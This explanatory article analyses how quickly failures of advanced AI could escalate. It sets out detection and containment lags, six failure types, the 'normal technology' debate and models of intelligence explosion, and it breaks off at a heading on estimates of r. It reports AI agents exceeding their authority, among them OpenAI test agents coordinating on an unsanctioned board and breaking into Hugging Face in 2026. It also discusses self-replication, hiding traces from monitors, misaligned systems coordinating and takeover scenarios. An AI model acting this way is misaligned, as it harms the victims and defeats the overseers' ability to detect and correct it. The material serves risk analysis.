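# How fast failures of advanced AI would escalate

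## What it means for an AI failure to escalate

An AI failure escalates when its harm grows from small and local to very large or impossible to undo. Researchers disagree about how fast that would happen with advanced AI, and the answer affects what governments and companies should do now. They can watch early failures and adjust if serious ones take years to develop, but if some take only hours, safeguards have to be in place before the failure starts.

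One side expects harm to unfold as people and institutions adopt AI, which leaves time to notice problems and adapt. The other side expects that capable AI agents (systems that carry out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line) could do serious damage at machine speed, or that AI abilities could rise too quickly for anyone to respond. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology" in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, are prominent holders of the slow view. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) gives a general form of the fast view. It argues that people need time to notice a problem and choose a response, and that events could come to move too fast for them to take any meaningful part. It compares this with stopping a car, where perfect brakes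 do not help a driver who has no time to react.

### Several speeds

AI Impacts distinguishes four things that "speed" can mean in this debate: AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, new AI systems may arrive faster than comparable technologies did, AI may produce other inventions such as weapons faster, and society may change faster as a result. Evidence about one does not settle the others. For example, a model's abilities can improve a great deal in a few months while the number of hospitals using it barely changes. The same model, running inside one company with the right passwords, can take thousands of actions in an afternoon.

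When thinking about escalation, it helps to separate how fast capability grows, how fast a system acts once it is running, and how fast its use spreads. The spread of a technology through an economy, as people and organisations change how they work, is usually called diffusion.

Escalation time runs from the start of a failure until its harm becomes very large or cannot be undone. Detection time runs from the same point until someone able to act notices the failure. A warning sign that leads nobody to step in does not yet count as detection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there were signs of trouble well before July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

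Attribution means working out which system caused a harm and who runs it, and it can take longer than detection. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* recounts that when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it knew that an autonomous agent framework had run the attack but not which language model was behind it. OpenAI admitted its agent's role the following week. The target of an attack can defend its own machines without knowing which model is behind it, but only the operator of the agents can switch them off.

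Containment means stopping a failure from causing further harm, whereas recoverability is how fully and how quickly people can repair the damage afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that shutting down the source may not undo the earlier damage once people have acted on harmful outputs or the effects have reached other systems. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adds a step between containment and recovery called "threat neutralisation", in which responders must remove the cause before they lift the emergency measures, or the failure will start again.

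*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) divides reversibility more finely, into four layers: containing the incident, regaining control, restoring the technical systems and restoring society to its earlier state. The last is separate because the first three can be achieved without it. After a leak of medical records, for example, a hospital can close the security hole, take back its accounts and restore its database from a backup within a day, but the records will still be public.

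*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) splits a developer's response into three lags: from an agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to mitigation. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Most of the delay came after that, as the run continued for another two and a half hours.

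Other reviews take longer. Anthropic, another large developer, reports that people review about 50 transcripts a week, almost always within a week of a transcript's creation. At that rate, reviewing an incident with 5,000 flags would take nearly two years, although Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could speed up in an emergency.

Human response times can also shrink. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a response as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but these stages can overlap, and an automatic limit can cut a system off before anyone understands what went wrong. AI may also speed up the defenders, which AI Impacts lists among the main objections to its own argument. Hugging Face said its own AI had been integral to finding and investigating the July breach.

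### A three-day response

Suppose people need three days from the start of a failure to notice and stop it. In that time, a harm that doubles every hour would double 72 times and so grow by a factor of almost five thousand billion billion. No real harm grows that far, since one that began with a single person would exceed the world's population after 33 hours. In practice, the harm would reach its limit long before people stopped it, because every vulnerable computer would already be affected or every accessible account emptied.

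In three days, a harm that doubles every week grows by about 35 percent, while one that doubles every year grows by less than 1 percent.

The growth depends on the response time divided by the doubling time, so a faster response helps by very different amounts in the three cases. Cutting the response time from three days to 36 hours reduces the growth of harm that doubles every week from 35 percent to 16 percent. The same cut may do nothing about harm that doubles every hour, which could already have reached its ceiling. Responders would have to arrive within a few hours to limit that harm, and even after three hours it would be eight times its initial size.

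Because failures have ceilings, a fast one doesn't necessarily grow large. A failure that doubles every hour but can only reach one company's test servers may end as a nuisance, while a slow one with access to a national payment system can grow much larger. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, grade failures of control by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A very fast failure can score low on both measures.

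Some harms do not grow this way, because they happen in a single step. An agent that deletes the only copy of a company's records does all the damage at once. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, includes cases where an agent finished a consequential action faster than anyone could reasonably react, and others where it went ahead without pausing for human approval. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not work for agents whose actions are irreversible. The useful safeguards against single-step harms are those in place beforehand, such as a required approval or a limit on what the agent can access.

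### Six types of failure

The failures that people have in mind when they argue about speed are very different from each other. They fall into six types.

1. Faults in deployed systems. A product in ordinary use gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action, and nobody intended harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* records that AI at NewsBreak, a news app, published an invented account of a Christmas Day murder. The story spread online and the local police had to debunk it in public.

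2. Agents acting outside their authority. An agent takes consequential actions that its operator did not authorise, which makes the event a loss-of-control incident. The research organisation METR (2026) investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Of these agents, 700 went on to take part in the attack.

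3. Deliberate misuse, chiefly cyber and biological. A person uses AI to break into computers, say, or to make a pathogen. The AI may matter only at an early stage: a pathogen, once released, spreads at its own rate, and switching off the model does nothing to slow it. Gomez and colleagues add that a developer may see its model give help with a weapon and have no view of the harm that follows elsewhere.

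4. AI systems that copy themselves and persist outside control. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of modestly capable agents spread over cloud servers and consumer devices. Each is unsophisticated, but together they are hard to eradicate. Autonomous replication is among the precursor abilities that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking.

5. Takeover after a rapid capability gain. AI moves far beyond human ability in a short time, perhaps through an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress keeps accelerating), and then takes control from people who can no longer stop it.

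6. Gradual loss of human influence as institutions come to rely on AI. People hand over more and more of the work and the decisions, and lose the skills and the oversight that they would need to take them back. Gruetzemacher calls this "slow capture" and expects it to take years.

Humans end up no longer in charge in both of the last two types, but in different ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes scenarios in which people passively cede control from those in which AI systems actively undermine it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would cause humans to lose control even if no AI gained it. Cases can also move between types. For example, an agent that exceeds its authority might then copy itself to machines that its operator cannot reach.

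Discussions of escalation are harder to follow because "loss of control" has no settled meaning, so two people can agree that it has already happened and mean quite different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase only for cases in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A bill introduced in 2025 by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, has a far wider definition that includes a system merely operating beyond the scope its operators intended. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: a "deviation" that is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control that is costly but possible to contain, and a "strict" one that ends in human extinction.

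There is little reason to expect all six scenarios to unfold on the same timescale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they differ in how quickly they would appear, and that experts disagree about how likely they are. Even accidents could vary in speed. Gruetzemacher describes both a slow capture that takes years and a "cascade event", in which a feedback loop between AI systems outpaces human oversight, as in a stock-market flash crash.

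Gruetzemacher also recommends different responses to the two kinds of failure. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading in a falling market, because a runaway interaction ends when the connection breaks. Against an AI that works to undermine human control he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, because an adversary adapts and might leave dormant copies that restart when the emergency measures end. The proposal has not been put into practice, and it does not address detection. This omission matters most for slow capture, which he classes as an accident but which moves too slowly to trip a circuit breaker.

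### Slow harms that go unnoticed

A slow harm gives people time to respond only if they notice it while they can still reverse it. Gomez and colleagues ran into the problem of noticing slow harms when they wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten documented cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but badly for what the paper calls "standing conditions", low-level harms across a large population with no clear beginning or end.

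One of the ten cases concerned psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That figure does not show that the chatbot caused any of it, and nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the harm would have happened anyway. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, applies to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding small ones together. When Gomez and colleagues grouped the conversations into a cluster, their criteria did catch the case. They suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. Ten cases are too few to show how often slow harms are missed, but this one shows that a reporting rule can miss a large harm because it considers incidents only one at a time.

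The cause of a harm does not necessarily become easier to identify with time. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that tracing a transport accident to a faulty product is fairly straightforward, whereas research on the harms of social media remains inconclusive and contested after years of mass use.

Small early failures can also go unrecognised as warnings. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, relief valves like the one that stuck open in the accident had stuck open several times. According to the National Academies' *Understanding Accident Precursors*, each of those incidents was a precursor to a possible core meltdown, but few if any reactor engineers at the time would have believed that operators could fail to recognise the symptoms. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that failures of AI agents went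 undetected at the time in 152 of 695 cases, a count that cannot include failures nobody ever found.

A harm that doubles every year barely grows in three days, but if nobody notices it for ten years, it will have grown about a thousandfold before anyone responds. By then it may also be hard to reverse. An agency that has used AI to make its benefits decisions for a decade may no longer employ anyone who can make them by hand, so switching the system off would stop the payments.

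## The argument that harm moves at the pace of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the main case for the slow view in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies because people had to change how they worked before they saw much benefit. They expect AI to follow the same course and think its risks also depend on adoption.

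The essay separates four stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces a new AI method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products, adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use one, and diffusion follows as more people and firms do the same. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, gives the AI code editor as an example. Companies built these editors on language models, individuals began to make simple apps with them, and in the last stage people would personalise software to an extreme degree.

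Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that AI causes harm mainly once people deploy it. A developer may greatly improve a model in a few months, but the improvement does not affect patients until hospitals use the model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they apply this even to AI that improves itself. They write that many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

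Organisations also decide how much to entrust to a system, and according to the essay, they give it consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in minor work. In its example, a robot's owner sends it to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, people shut it down and redesign it, and nobody puts a machine that takes orders so literally in charge of anything important. Small failures that affect few people would therefore appear early, before serious ones.

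Narayanan and Kapoor present all this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. That limits what the argument can show about escalation, since AI could spread slowly in most fields and still produce a few very fast failures.

Some critics object to the word "normal" itself, including Watters (2026) in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a November talk on AI in education. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but still argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. A technology could do that slowly, so the dispute over the label does not settle how fast failures would escalate.

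### The evidence for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. In the essay, they attribute much of the lag in adopting newer methods to safety, because a complex model can fail in ways that its testers did not anticipate.

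Its main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the health software company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. In testing, the tool could use this input to identify cases that a doctor had already diagnosed. In hospitals, a prediction is useful only before the doctor acts, when there is no prescription yet for the tool to use.

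The case shows why hospitals are right to be cautious about complex models. It is weaker evidence that systems prove reliable in minor tasks first, because hospitals were already using the tool on patients when it failed.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects much faster progress, argues that the example is out of date. Doctors began typing treatment plans into ChatGPT without waiting for a medical director to buy a sepsis predictor, and 76 percent of doctors in one study had used it for clinical decisions. The group argues more generally that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay offers a partial answer: counts of users are a poor measure of how much people use a tool or rely on it. But even a single consultation with a chatbot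 can lead a doctor to harm a patient.

The essay takes a longer historical example from the economist Paul David's work on electrification. Electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained their workers.

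David explained why the benefits were delayed, but harms may need much less preparation. A factory owner had to rebuild to get the most out of electricity, but faulty wiring could burn the factory down in the first week. An AI agent might take years to raise a firm's productivity, but it could delete the firm's records on the first day.

Self-driving cars are the essay's example of slow improvement in a dangerous setting. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. This took over two decades because developers could not safely put cars that drove poorly on many more roads. Companies that took more risks did worse. Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its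 self-driving unit, while Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, moved ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety contributed to these results, though they compare only four companies, in an industry where crashes are public and easy to trace.

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It thinks the two decades reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and that this efficiency could improve. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at the funder Open Philanthropy, raised a related possibility in a conversation with Narayanan published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Skills learned from games, code and simulations might carry over to messier work, which would let developers skip much of the slow testing in the real world. Narayanan agreed that this would count heavily against his thesis.

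Some harmful skills may hardly require the slow testing even now. The essay's speed limit applies to tasks that developers cannot easily simulate and in which errors do serious damage. Hacking often meets neither condition, because an attacker can run a copy of the target's software on a private machine and fail to break into it thousands of times without consequences.

### Which failures need adoption

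Two of the six types of failure depend on wide adoption: faults in deployed systems, and the gradual loss of human influence.

A fault in a product can directly harm only the people the product reaches. Slow adoption limits that number, but a fault in an already popular product can spread quickly because a software company can change the product for everyone at once. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an update that the project describes as untested, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours, to an audience X had taken years to build, before the company briefly took it down.

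Gradual loss of influence does move at the pace of adoption. However, the reliability test offers little protection against it, because institutions hand over more work when a system performs well. Cotra described a future in which human chief executives are formally in charge but must let AI make every decision, because all their competitors do. Narayanan thought the world was "definitely headed" there, over decades, but was not sure it was a safety risk. He compared it with the internet, which no company can now do without. The comparison supports his timetable, but also shows that a technology adopted gradually can be hard to give up.

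The other failures can begin with very few users. An agent that exceeds its authority needs only one operator willing to run it, and its victims do not have to be customers. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to break in. A system that copies itself needs machines to run on, but their owners may not know it is there. Narayanan told Cotra that people should assume every model will be capable of escape and self-reproduction, and that safety should not rely on this being difficult. He would rather see weak models spread while defences develop alongside them, because a world that had blocked every weak model would have no practice when a strong one escaped.

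Takeover after a rapid capability gain is harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and think a world far beyond the one their essay describes is too distant to reason about usefully. The AI Futures Project says its case requires early adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their latest models for their own work, with little regulation to slow them.

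Cotra similarly argued that the last job to be automated has to wait for the most conservative adopter, but the first explosive harm can happen wherever conditions allow it. She worried that companies would use AI mostly for further AI research, so that the rest of the world would see little change until very late. Narayanan answered that the effects outside AI companies would be gradual, whatever happened inside them. Cotra later asked whether he would change his mind if AI systems inside the companies reached the level of team leads, handled purchasing and moved large sums of money. He agreed that this would be strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

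The essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs deeper analysis. This is a large omission for an argument about speed. The AI Futures Project points to $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Armed forces need not wait for consumers to trust a system, and they can keep its early failures secret, so outsiders might never see the minor incidents they are supposed to learn from.

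### Misuse and the offence-defence balance

A criminal can use AI without retraining staff or satisfying a regulator. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that an attacker does not need to go through slow organisational adoption to cause harm. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson in their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They apply the slow-diffusion argument to jobs, and base their argument about misuse on the offence-defence balance (whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more) and on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

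This was more a clarification than a retreat, since the 2025 essay had already said that the main defences against misuse lie outside the model. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, it recommended better email filters and browser protections. But it means that figures on how slowly companies adopt AI are almost no use for estimating how quickly an attacker could do damage.

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised the original essay and largely agreed with it about the economy. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, growth was average and unemployment was still under 5 percent. He was less comfortable with the analogy to earlier inventions, writing that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

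Thompson objected, by Narayanan and Kapoor's account, that AI brings cyber and biological risks and could quickly become dangerous in many other fields, through abilities that even its developers do not foresee. Past technologies would then be a poor guide. He concluded that governments may need extraordinary powers, including the power to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

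Most of their reply concerns the remedy. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been enormously expensive, and enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They say models that anyone can obtain are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions on AI companies would gain only a few months unless governments also controlled what researchers could publish. They would rather invest in protecting schools, hospitals and power grids, and in screening orders for synthetic biology.

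Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of the danger itself on a precedent. Automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. These tools were free for anyone to use, and they became a mainstay of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful. For a time, the early internet favoured attackers so much that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

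Agents are a harder case than fuzzers. After a fuzzer finds a flaw, a person must still work out how to exploit it, whereas a capable agent can do both and then start on the next target. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan himself said that automated defences have to work in seconds for defenders to have the advantage.

Many organisations are much slower than that. Help Net Security's *Most organizations need six months or longer to roll out new security controls* (2026) describes a Cisco survey of 8,000 security professionals. Only 21 percent said their organisation could switch on a new security control within six months, even with the budget approved. One security chief in India recalled an incident in which nobody was sure who had the authority to shut down the affected systems. Cisco sells security products and the respondents were judging their own employers, so the exact share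 is uncertain.

Still, six months is longer than the "few months" by which Narayanan and Kapoor think freely available models trail the best ones. An organisation could start work on the day a leading company demonstrated a new method of attack and still be unprotected when attackers could download an equally capable model. Defenders usually have to go through a slow process of organisational change that attackers skip.

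A biological attack has more slow steps. The attacker must obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and learn the practical skills, and each step gives governments a chance to intervene. Those chances end when someone releases a pathogen. Narayanan told Cotra that the world was in "a terrible position" on pandemics even without AI, and that governments should spend heavily on the problem.

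Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming" and blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedure. Their plan for dealing with misuse therefore depends on institutions moving faster than they have in the past, but their economic forecast assumes that institutions will keep changing slowly.

### The September 2026 revisions

Narayanan and Kapoor revised parts of their argument in September 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their developers' control. They wrote that the original essay had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because they had underplayed its "jaggedness", its tendency to be far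 better at some tasks than others.

The admission about development and evaluation affects the timescale most. In the original argument, a dangerous system had to get past product teams, customers and regulators, who all had time to object, before it could do much harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so there were no customers to lose or product to withdraw. Counting such a test as a deployment would preserve the claim that harm comes from deployment, but most of the people who were supposed to slow the process would still be missing.

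The original essay also relied on market forces, on the grounds that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying. That pressure works on products, but it is much weaker on a model that a company is still testing in private, because good security takes time and buyers can't see whether the company has it.

Narayanan told Cotra in April 2025 that "we're in a pretty good place" on cybersecurity. He saw no evidence in any field that capability gains were shifting the balance towards attackers. If that happened in cybersecurity, he said, it would suggest that there was a level of capability at which to consider slowing down. By September 2026, he and Kapoor thought it plausible, though not certain, that AI agents would upset the balance. They believed that agents might soon make widespread attacks possible and that the risk warranted urgent action.

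They still saw one reason to expect a slower rise in crime. Most cybercriminals use fairly simple techniques, and their main obstacle is turning a break-in into money. A better hacking tool does not remove that obstacle, but it would not hold back a government that wanted to disable a power grid, or an agent pursuing a test score.

Later evidence on the balance between attackers and defenders is mostly opinion. IT Brew's *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity*, published in December, reports that AI had greatly reduced the cost of finding software vulnerabilities but not the cost of fixing them. Kara Sprague, chief executive of the security company HackerOne, believed that technology as a whole was less secure than a year earlier. She has a commercial interest in that view and gave no measurements to support it. Narayanan had wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders,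 like one that the US defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016, so that researchers could see which side was gaining.

### The continuity hypothesis

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour becomes visible in minor incidents before it can do serious harm. They see the incidents of 2026 as support for it, because the agents' behaviour became widely known and drew a fierce public reaction while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm.

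In 2025, Cotra asked Narayanan why he expected so much warning. He replied that progress would probably be continuous by default and that researchers could help make it so by measuring the right things. He added that policy would be in "a very bad place" without the hypothesis, because people could then demand costly preparations for a danger that had shown no signs, much as they might for an alien landing. That is a reason to want early warnings, but it does not make them more likely. And if continuity depends partly on good measurement, progress may be discontinuous where nobody is measuring.

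A continuous change can be very fast. The AI Futures Project says its forecasts contain no discontinuities, and compares them to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. *Continuity Assumptions* makes the same distinction with a drawing of a cliff that looks like a vertical step from a distance but has an unbroken slope.

The amount of warning depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose that AI starts to cause minor incidents at one level of capability and can do serious harm at eight times that level, which is three doublings away. People would have a year to respond to the first incidents if capability doubled every four months, but only three months if it doubled every month. Most organisations in the Cisco survey could not switch on a single security control in six months.

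Even a long warning is useless if nobody acts on it. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA was close enough to a working rocket that its engineers could find out exactly what had gone wrong and correct it. The page contrasts this with AI, which can behave in ways no one predicted. After an unexplained failure, people may know that there is a danger but not how to remove it.

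A small incident may also fail to persuade people that a much larger one is possible. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* observes that many people are waiting for more evidence, partly because the harms of current AI are so unlike those its authors fear from future systems. *Preparing for a warning shot* is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since it accepts that the old assumption of no meaningful warning now looks weaker. But it objects that almost no one is working out what to do when a warning arrives.

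The response in 2026 was mixed. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The company then disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a system for reporting such incidents. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for slower development. But warning signs inside OpenAI weeks before the breach had not prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that whether companies will meaningfully change their behaviour remains an open question, and they treat the answer as a test of their framework.

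People also disagreed about what the incidents were a warning of. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while many security specialists saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) rejected the popular description of the events but accepted that AI systems pose risks. Corey Thuen, who runs the security company Gravwell, told IT Brew that much of the talk about AI "going rogue" was marketing hype. These interpretations call for different responses, and any time people spend choosing between them uses up part of the warning period.

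Concealment is a deeper problem for the hypothesis. The agents of 2026 hid their traces badly, but later ones may do it better. Minor incidents would then become harder to find as the systems became more dangerous. Fewer reports could mean either that AI was safer or that it was better at avoiding detection. The known incidents also cannot show how many others went undetected.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this in 2025. They called deception by AI an engineering problem and argued that progress in AI would improve detection too. Developers can examine the inside of a model, and a system that uses deception to get past one safeguard still has to get past others. Cotra was unsure that AI could be trusted to do the checking. She said that if powerful systems were misaligned in similar ways, they might coordinate, so people could not count on some of them to restrain the others.

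Real incidents are a poor guide to which side is right, because successful deceptions are missing from the record. Developers could learn more by planting known examples of misbehaviour in ordinary activity logs and measuring what share their monitors find. If that share fell from one generation of models to the next, the early warnings that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would be disappearing.

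## The argument that capability gains could outrun any response

The length of any warning depends on how fast AI improves. Until recently, people did almost all the research that improves it. If AI systems take over that research, each generation could help build a better one, and progress that would have taken years might take months. A government that began responding to one system could face a much more capable one by the time it acted.

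### Takeoff speeds from Good to Christiano

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design machines better than itself, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that this conclusion does not follow automatically. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or progress may be limited by something the machine cannot supply, such as computing power.

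Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the idea in blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI could go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours, leaving everyone else behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate innovations, spread across firms that trade with and copy one another, so that no project would get far ahead. If Hanson was right, a system that escaped control would at least face others of similar ability.

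The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which is long enough for governments to debate and build new institutions. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so people would have to rely almost entirely on preparations they had already made. Bostrom described the speed as the effort and skill that go into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Current models of takeoff have the same two parts.

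Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that takeoff would be continuous. He expected that before anyone built an extremely capable AI, someone would build a slightly worse one, and people would already be using it. He defined this "slow" takeoff as one in which the world's economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even that four-year doubling would require growth of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent in recent decades.

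According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson later estimated that a continuous takeoff would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do them all. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. These figures describe what AI would be able to do, and employers might take much longer to use it. The article also points out that if a gradual takeoff and a faster one end on the same date, AI is more capable at every earlier point in the gradual one, so dangerous abilities could arrive sooner.

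Christiano believes progress will be gradual, but he is not confident that there is enough time. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### A model of AI that improves AI

Much of the current version of the argument comes from Forethought, a research nonprofit where Davidson works. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. They focus on software, which a company can use as soon as it is written. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe this loop alongside two others, in chip technology and chip production,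 which depend on factories.

The usual model holds computing power fixed and follows the level of AI software, A. When A doubles, developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. R stands for research effort, and the growth rate of A is proportional to:

R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

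While people do the research, R depends on how many researchers companies hire. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so in the model R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate then becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is below 1, the software still improves, but its growth rate keeps falling.

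Suppose β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, so r is 1.2. Each time the software doubles, the extra research effort multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, while the greater difficulty multiplies it by 0.71. Together they make growth about 7 percent faster. The table shows what happens over ten doublings if the first takes three months and β stays at 0.5.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
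|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.6 months | 42 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 1.6 months | 22 months |
| 2 | 4 days | 10 months |

Ten doublings multiply the software level by about a thousand. Even at r = 0.8, where each doubling takes longer than the last, this takes only three and a half years. The starting speed can matter more than whether r exceeds 1. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings at r = 0.8 would take 14 months, compared with 22 months at r = 1.2 with the slower start.

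Davidson has suggested that capability could rise a thousandfold in a year, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. If that means ten doublings of A, the example would need either an r of about 1.8 or, at r = 1.2, a first doubling that takes about seven weeks.

A thousandfold gain in software would not make a system a thousand times as clever. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling in software adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so it would add about 45 points. That is nearly three times the 16-point difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the lower-scoring Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. This would be a very large change within two years, but we cannot tell from the index whether it would be enough for a system to take control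 from people.

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and the equation reaches infinity, after about 45 months at r = 1.2, which no real system can do. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because those models leave out the time each loop takes. A company has to train a new model and put it to work before that model can help build the next. Growth cannot reach infinity unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

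Ord's limit matters most in the extreme cases. If a training run takes several weeks, it would be hard to double the software level in four days, as the model predicts at r = 2. But at r = 1.2, even the tenth doubling takes about seven weeks. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, and a government with a three-year legislative process could not keep up with that either.

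### Estimates of r

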